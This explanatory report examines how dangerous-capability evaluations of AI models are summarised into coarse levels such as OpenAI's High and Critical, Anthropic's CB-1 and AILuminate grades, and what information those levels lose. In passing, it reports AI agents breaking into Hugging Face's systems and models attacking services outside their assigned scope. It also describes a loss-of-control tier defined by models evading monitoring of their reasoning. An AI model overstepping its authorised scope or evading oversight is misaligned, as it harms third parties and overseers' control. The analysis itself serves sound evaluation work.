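# Coarse rating scales for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

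## What these evaluations measure and what a rating does with the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and private testing bodies run their own. The public often sees the result as a level, which is one category on a short scale, such as "High" or "Critical". Each level is defined in a sentence or two describing what a model must be able to do to belong there, and rating a model means assigning it to a level. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few vetted customers. It rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, up from "High" for GPT-5.6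 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

That one-word rating summarized many test results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) lists several, including a score of 48.5% on a benchmark called ExploitGym, where the older model had scored 32.1%. A person who reads only "Critical" sees none of these results. Whether that matters depends on what the results were and what the person has to decide.

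*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) made the early case for such tests. It separated a model's capability to cause extreme harm, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, from its propensity to do so. It also proposed a cautious rule of thumb of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Capability levels follow much the same logic, since they describe what a model could do if someone misused it, not whether anyone will.

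### The kinds of result

The easiest evidence to collect is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes such question sets, ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The model scored 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points. Despite the small margin of error, the score applies to only one version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model named Beam, gives results under the same test name for only 107 questions, because its developers left out the 172 that need images. Refusals also make scores harder to compare. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Two other models did better on the questions they answered, but one refused 35% of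 the test and the other over 90%.

A percentage score is hard to interpret on its own, so testers compare the model with human experts. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the virology test. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, against a reference mark of 31%, which is above the median score of expert biologists answering questions from their own fields. All 13 models in the comparison beat that mark, so it no longer distinguishes between them, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. Beating the mark also does not show what an untrained person could do at a laboratory bench with the model's help.

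Uplift studies measure how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools. The cleanest method is to assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked unguided on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

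Nine successes in total are too few to show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. In a post hoc analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated roughly a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with an upper bound of 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

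In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours pushing a model towards harmful tasks and then write down their judgement. Three of SecureBio's virology and microbiology specialists spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. They thought its tendency to fall back on generalities probably limits its help to novices, but that an experienced person might still benefit from its guidance on where to direct research. This judgement is useful because no benchmark score distinguishes between those two kinds of attacker, but it is hard to check. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) notes that expert red teams at OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgement, without control groups or preset statistical thresholds. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline of what motivated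 people could do with an ordinary web search, a gap that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls critical.

Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by counting the steps it completes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack, but the model's performance was still rising when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A newer version of the same model, which AISI tested later, finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

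Developers do not run all of these evaluations on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, describes a rough order. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer already judged safe, testing can usually stop. Otherwise, testers ask whether the model removes a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If they can find no remaining bottleneck, they simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that each method also rests on its own assumptions about the attacker. A trial with novices and a memo by three virologists have no common unit, so a group of people has to make a judgement.

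### One invented model, from results to level

Tern, the model in this example, is invented, as are its developer and all its numbers. The developer rates cyber capability as Moderate, High or Critical, and defines Critical in words as "can carry out a complete attack on a corporate network without human help".

Testers run the AI model Tern ten times on a simulated network with 30 steps. It completes 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 30 steps, a mean of 15.4. It answers 58% of a 200-question benchmark correctly, against an expert median of 45%. Two outside specialists spend 15 hours with it and write that it is a capable assistant that loses track of what it is doing in long operations. The developer's working rule rates a mean of 10 to 16 steps High and anything above 16 Critical. A safety committee reads a summary and finds that the average run matches the specialists' impression.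 The company then publishes "Tern: High".

Here is what fell away:

- **Sample size.** There were ten runs. One complete attack in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%.
- **Spread.** Nine runs stopped between steps 11 and 17 and one went all the way. No run looked much like "15.4, with some noise".
- **Elicitation effort**, meaning the work that testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. One engineer spent three days on it, with a fifth of the token budget that AISI gave Mythos Preview.
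- **The worst result.** In one run Tern did exactly what the definition of Critical describes. The mean absorbed it.
- **Distance to the next threshold.** Tern sat 0.6 steps below Critical. Had its weakest run reached step 18 instead of step 11, the mean would have been 16.1 and the level would have changed.

A second invented model that completes 11 steps every time, and has never come near finishing, gets the same word.

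The details behind a rating need not be secret. Developers usually release a system card with a model. This report includes the model's safety tests and sometimes runs to more than 200 pages. People who see only the rating, in a headline, procurement form or slide, miss these details.

### What a scale of levels can carry

Levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no defined distance between them. The term comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which distinguished four types of scale. A nominal scale only names things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks them, like the hardness scale for minerals. An interval scale has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, like length or weight. Stevens used invariance to test whether a statistic suits a scale. Any renumbering of an ordinal scale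 that preserves the order is equally valid, so a conclusion that depends on the numbering is an artefact.

Averages fail this test. In an invented example, the levels Low, Moderate, High and Critical are numbered 1 to 4. One developer has two Moderate models and one Critical model, for a mean of 2.67. A rival has three High models, for a mean of 3, and so looks more dangerous. If Critical is numbered 10 instead, the order of the levels is unchanged, but the first developer's mean rises to 4.67 and it now looks more dangerous than its rival. The medians, Moderate and High, are the same under either numbering, and Stevens allowed medians. But the median is stable only because it ignores how far up the scale the first developer's third model lies, which is what one would most like to know when the harms are very severe.

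Stevens granted that psychologists average ranks all the time, often fruitfully, but said that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, rejected the prohibition altogether, arguing that the right calculation depends on the question and that supposedly forbidden statistics have proved useful in practice. This is a fair reply when the steps are roughly even, but there is little reason to expect even steps between capability levels. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires. The definitions do not specify how many times worse CB-2 is than CB-1,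 which an analyst would need to know to estimate expected harm.

A band is the range of underlying capability or risk that one level covers. A cut point is the value at which a particular decision-maker would act differently. In an invented example, High covers models that complete a simulated attack in 10% to 50% of attempts. A hospital's head of security would pay for round-the-clock monitoring once attackers could rent a model that succeeds more than 30% of the time, so her cut point is 30%. One model on the market succeeds 12% of the time and another 45%. Both are High, so she cannot tell from the level that only the second warrants the monitoring. If her cut point were 10%, the level would be enough for her to decide.

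When an estimate is reported only as a level, the reader sees the level's full range, however narrow the estimate was, and cannot tell if the estimate straddled two levels. Krisper (2021) calls this range compression in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Levels also exaggerate small differences near a boundary. If the boundary is at 50%, success rates of 49% and 51% fall into different levels even though they hardly differ.

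### Capability, risk and the tail

A model's capability is what it can do, while its risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, given who uses it and which safeguards (measures against misuse, theft or unwanted actions) are in place. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. Because the weights are identical, the same capability level applies to both, although their risks may differ. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2. A table that lists only "CB-1" omits that uncertainty.

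Tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from unlikely but very severe outcomes, can make up most of the total. Suppose a model creates a 10% chance each year of an incident costing $10 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one costing $200 billion (invented figures). The first adds $1 million a year to expected harm and the second adds $20 million. About 95% of the expected harm therefore comes from an event that will almost certainly not happen in any given year, and that a few dozen test runs would be very unlikely to reveal.

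### Who reads a rating

The developer's board decides whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or pay for stronger safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted test results to help decide whether a training run should continue. The board can ask for the full results, but most other readers depend on what the developer publishes.

A regulator must judge whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to demand more tests or tighter limits. A customer, such as a bank, decides whether to build the model into its own systems. Because other people could use the model against it, the customer also decides how fast to repair its defences. An insurer sets a premium and decides which losses to exclude, so it needs some idea of how often losses occur and how large they get. Krisper remarks that insurers work hard to model such factors because million-dollar decisions depend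 on them. Members of the public decide how far to trust the company and what to ask of their politicians, usually based on the level and a news story.

Two questions matter to all of these readers. The first is whether a model with a small chance of enabling a catastrophe gets the same level as a model with none. The second is whether readers would make better decisions with the full results than with the level alone.

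## The rating scales in use

The ratings in news stories about AI safety, such as "Critical", "Very Good" and "C+", measure different things. The developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rate what a model can do, and only their ratings are based on dangerous-capability evaluations. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, rates how a model responds to harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rates companies' conduct.

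Capability scales are common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and lists capability thresholds among the policies' shared elements. The scales of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in how many levels they have, what the levels mean and what a company must do when a model reaches one.

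### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored a model before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. The score that determined release therefore described the model and its safeguards together. A model capable of explaining how to make a weapon could score Medium and be released if it reliably refused to do so.

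In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a level describes capability alone, and OpenAI judges safeguards separately. The scale now has only two levels, High and Critical, because OpenAI dropped the lower two, which played no part in its decisions. High means a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical means it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

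OpenAI defines the High and Critical levels separately for each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to tools and equipment, carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human help.

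In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

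OpenAI's remaining area is AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be several months in which a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, took a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

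OpenAI's biology definition compares the help a novice gets from a model with an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the comparison group had the internet of 2025. Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, a new model can be High even if it offers a novice almost nothing that last year's models did not. The level therefore reflects how much all AI progress since 2021 helps a novice, and is a poor measure of the added risk from one more release.

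To assign a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then add what it calls deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders may contribute tests and opinions, but OpenAI assigns the level.

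A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, even for a model that has not changed, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

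Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A significant number of Astra workloads stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

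Version 2 calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice OpenAI slowed down, pausing some training for two weeks, continuing smaller runs under stricter controls and holding back its largest planned run until 28 August. It attributed these pauses partly to Astra's capabilities and partly to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

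On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale that month, with its most advanced cyber abilities open at first only to a small group of testers. The Critical rating therefore did not mean "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised a revision, but two weeks later it rated Astra by the definition from version 2.

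### OpenAI's tiers and its two measures of severe harm

OpenAI has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 in response to disclosure rules in California and the European Union. The scale has Tiers 1 to 3 for each of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better there than testing beforehand. A model with no manipulation tier may therefore still be good at manipulating people.

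Much of the wording comes from the older scale. Tier 3 for cyber uses almost the same wording as Critical. Tier 2 repeats the High definition, including the bottlenecks and the "reasonably hardened" targets, and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The CBRN tiers match the biological and chemical levels just as closely. Tier 1 has no counterpart in version 2. A Tier 1 model gives help no better than public resources, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.

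High and cyber Tier 2 do not match perfectly. OpenAI lists examples beside the definition of Tier 2, such as long-running stealthy campaigns, technical novelty in finding flaws, and consistent performance across an operation. A model that automates the discovery of ordinary flaws but cannot keep a campaign hidden for long meets the definition of High. It qualifies for Tier 2 only if the examples are illustrations rather than requirements.

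Loss of control has no close equivalent in OpenAI's older scale. A model at Tier 2 for loss of control works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The older scale rates self-improvement, which depends on research ability, not evasion. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

The two documents differ most in the size of the harm they cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework counts as a systemic risk any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions"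 at least $200 billion, the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, the older document, are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

In an invented example, criminals use a model to shut down a region's hospitals, causing eighty deaths and $3 billion in losses. This harm is well above the figures in the Frontier Governance Framework and far below those in the Preparedness Framework. The model's rating need not differ between the two, since Critical and Tier 3 both describe what the model can do and do not mention deaths. The difference in figures matters when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards that prevent attacks with thousands of deaths but would have allowed this one could be sufficient under the Preparedness Framework but not under the Frontier Governance Framework.

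OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch, writing that the older framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". In that framework, it adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. Its announcement of the new document, OpenAI (2026), calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. "Tier 3" and "Critical" are based on different ideas of severe harm, but a reader who sees the first in a legal filing and the second in a press release would still reasonably assume that they share one.

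A level's name and position on its scale can also mislead. The same cyber capability is rated High in one document, where that is the lower of two levels, and Tier 2 in the other, where that is the middle of three. As a result, the capability sounds alarming in the first document and moderate in the second.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, at version 3.1 since April 2026, sets critical capability levels separately for each kind of risk. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In version 3.0 of the framework, a model reached the first cyber level if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected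 harm on a severe scale.

This definition is closer to a statement about risk than OpenAI's definitions are. Expected harm depends on the number of attackers and the strength of their targets' defences, as well as on the model. In principle, an unchanged model could reach the level because defences had weakened.

Because capability can grow quickly between tests, Google DeepMind also uses early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, a result that a model should reach some time before it reaches the critical capability level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' published terms. A headline that the model had "hit Google's cyber threshold" would be accurate but would mislead most readers into thinking it had reached the critical level.

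Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added tracked capability levels below the critical ones in some areas. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind runs the assessment, and governance bodies inside Google review its response.

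The word "critical" is also confusing, because Google DeepMind uses it for every level at which a risk becomes severe. In version 3.0, its first critical level for CBRN weapons concerned help for attackers with low to medium resources, which is nearer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. If both companies tested the same model, Google DeepMind might report that it had reached a critical capability level while OpenAI rated it High, even if they agreed about what the model can do.

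Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-1 corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High, and CB-2 to the half of OpenAI's Critical definition that deals with experts. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

A developer may treat a model as being at a given level because tests showed the capability, or because tests could not rule it out. OpenAI has openly done this as a precaution, without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. This policy is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it means that two models at the same level may differ greatly in the capabilities they have demonstrated.

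Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make their own determinations. Ordinary users see one consequence of CB-1 when Fable 5.1 blocks a biology request.

### AILuminate's grades for behaviour

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, tests whether a model gives harmful answers, not whether it could. It gives the model thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. A group of AI models judges which answers violate the benchmark's safety standard, and MLCommons assigns one of five grades: Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent.

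A model is graded Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violations, and this is the only fixed standard. The other grades depend on how the model's violation rate compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons built from open-weight (downloadable) models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference rate, Good if it is between half and one and a half times that rate, Fair if it is up to three times and Poor if it is higher.

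Suppose the reference system gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts (an invented figure). A model is then Poor above 6%, Fair from 3% to 6%, Good from 1% to 3%, and Very Good from 0.1% to 1%. If MLCommons later replaced the reference with a safer one that fails on 1% of prompts, a model with a rate of 0.8% would drop from Very Good to Good even though the model had not changed. These grades compare a model with a particular set of small models. A buyer who wants to know how often the model will give a harmful answer also needs the reference rate.

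A developer can advertise an AILuminate grade, and a customer can demand a minimum grade in a contract, but no release decision follows automatically from one. The grade suits a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public, because most of its users will ask ordinary questions and a few will ask for something harmful. It is much less useful for judging what a determined attacker could achieve.

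The difference is partly in which version of a model the testers use. For capability evaluations, OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, along with the best available software tools, to approximate what a skilled attacker could extract. AILuminate tests a model with its refusals in place, because refusals are much of what it measures. If someone later removes the refusals from an open-weight model by further training, its capability level still describes it but its AILuminate grade no longer does.

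OpenAI also reports how models behave, but as separate percentages. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. Neither figure affects whether a model is rated High or Critical. OpenAI and other companies are also working on a common rating for such tricks, known as jailbreaks.

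### The Future of Life Institute's letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, not models. For each edition, the institute collects evidence about the leading developers from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of independent experts reads the evidence and grades each company from A to F in several domains. The July 2025 edition had six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

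The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American university scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averages them into an overall grade. This is the kind of calculation that Stevens warned about, since nobody has shown that the step from F to D matters as much as the step from B to A. In July 2025 Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The overall grades did not show that every company received a D or lower for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly capable AI.

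The newest edition, from July 2026, again gives letter grades to companies. The grades can inform journalists, investors and job seekers, but they have no direct legal force, so a company that gets a D can still release its models. They also cover things that no model test could measure, such as whether employees can safely report wrongdoing. A grade does not change if the company releases a far more capable model the week after publication.

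### Reading one scale as another

In an invented example, three suppliers offer the same model to a bank whose procurement form has one box for "AI safety rating". One writes "High", the developer's rating of the model's biological weapons capability. Another writes "Very Good", the MLCommons grade for the model's answers. The third writes "C+", the Future of Life Institute's grade for the developer. The procurement officer ranks Very Good first, High second and C+ last. All three are correct, but the ranking is meaningless because the ratings measure different things.

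The scales also run in opposite directions. Excellent and A are favorable ratings, while High and Critical mean that a model could do more damage. In cybersecurity, High and Critical also mean that the model could do more for defenders, so a buyer who wants software flaws found and repaired may look for a Critical model.

A model with a higher capability rating can behave better than one with a lower rating, as GPT-6 Cyber did in one OpenAI test. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, one level lower, as High. To test whether each model would attack systems outside the scope of its assignment, OpenAI surrounded a hard task with services that were easy to break into. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that, without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside the scope in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51%. With the instructions,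 GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists it among the models the company has held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, which the High and Critical capability levels don't describe, so a customer comparing those levels could not tell why one model was on sale and the other was not.

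The table sets the scales side by side.

| Scale | What it rates | Levels | Who assigns them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Capability of a model | High, Critical | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, under its leadership and board | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capability of a model, for legal disclosure | Tiers 1 to 3; none for manipulation | OpenAI | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
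| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Capability of a model, partly defined by expected harm | Tracked and critical capability levels, with alert thresholds as early warnings | Google DeepMind, with review inside Google | Assessment, tighter security and safeguards |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological thresholds | Capability of a model | CB-1, CB-2 | Anthropic | At CB-1, blocks on certain biology requests in public models |
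| MLCommons, AILuminate | Behaviour of a model with its refusals in place | Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good, Excellent | MLCommons | Nothing automatic; buyers may require a grade |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Conduct of a company | Letter grades, A to F | A panel of independent experts | Nothing automatic; public pressure |

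## From test results to a verbal level

Levels are defined in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores show that it meets a definition. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes this judgment from a report on the automated tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for more evidence.

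### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be treated as High

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. That level requires that a model remove bottlenecks for attackers, which no single test can show. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI therefore studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, concluded that each had required the same three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

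OpenAI tested the ability to find and exploit flaws with professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, where the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. It tested the ability to carry out complete attacks with Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated network scenarios, of which the new model passed 12 and the old one 8.

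OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked operational consistency. On Cyber Range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would pass a scenario more often than not (56%), and would then get the same result as a model that never fails. CVE-Bench is better suited to measuring consistency because it averages over single attempts, but OpenAI ran only 34 challenges, three times each. The gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. The gap on Cyber Range is better evidence that the two models differ.

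GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the preset score on all three tests. OpenAI calls this "necessary but not sufficient" for High because the capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range lacks the defenders and clutter of a real network. A model that fails one of the tests is therefore probably not High, but a model that passes all three may not be High either. OpenAI also writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out but that "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

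Evidence from outside testers was mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, measured an average success rate of 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Scores for finding flaws and evading detection barely changed. The new model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations under realistic constraints. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software, and found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours. The CyScenarioBench result counts against the model being able to automate whole attacks, while the government's result suggests that it can automate much of the search for flaws. OpenAI treated the model as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level.

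### Irregular's cut-off

Irregular has also published a more mechanical method. In Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its curve crosses that line. Here are two invented models:

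| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Model B | 55% | 40% | 28% | 19% | 12% | 8% |

Both curves fall below 10% between difficulties 5 and 6, so both models get level 5. With a cut-off of 50%, Model A would get level 4 and Model B level 1. An attacker who needs reliable help with moderately hard tasks would much prefer Model A, but only Model B would be useful to someone who can make a hundred attempts at the hardest tasks.

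Irregular accepts that the single number loses information but argues that decisions often require one. Its method has an advantage over a committee's judgement because anyone with the same data and cut-off would get the same level. People still have to judge how difficult each task is and where to set the cut-off, but they do so before seeing how the model performs.

To get from capability levels to a risk level, Irregular lists the combinations of skills that would make a particular attack possible. A model poses the risk if it has any one of these combinations. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails cannot attack a large corporate network on its own. If it can also exploit flaws and move between machines at a basic level, the risk is much greater.

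### The High threshold for biology, term by term

OpenAI's one-sentence threshold for High in biology and chemistry requires that a model give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Almost every term in it needs a number that OpenAI does not supply.

The "basic relevant technical background" of a novice could mean one university course, a degree or a year in a laboratory, and people at these levels need very different amounts of help. "Known threats" range from poisons that might kill a few people to viruses that might kill millions. "Create" could mean producing a trace of the agent or enough to use as a weapon, in a month or in five years.

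"Enables" is the term that matters most for estimating harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, criticizes the threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Suppose that 10,000 novices want to make such a weapon. At 0.01% the model enables one of them, and at 100% all 10,000, but both models would meet the threshold. AI Lab Watch similarly criticizes the cyber threshold for referring to "automating" attacks, because a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it could replace them.

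"Meaningful" could refer to a ratio or a difference. Raising a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points. Published results can be ambiguous in the same way. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply about 4.5% with the model. If half had succeeded, it would imply 82%. The study also tested whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with models did not do significantly better at completing the core tasks.

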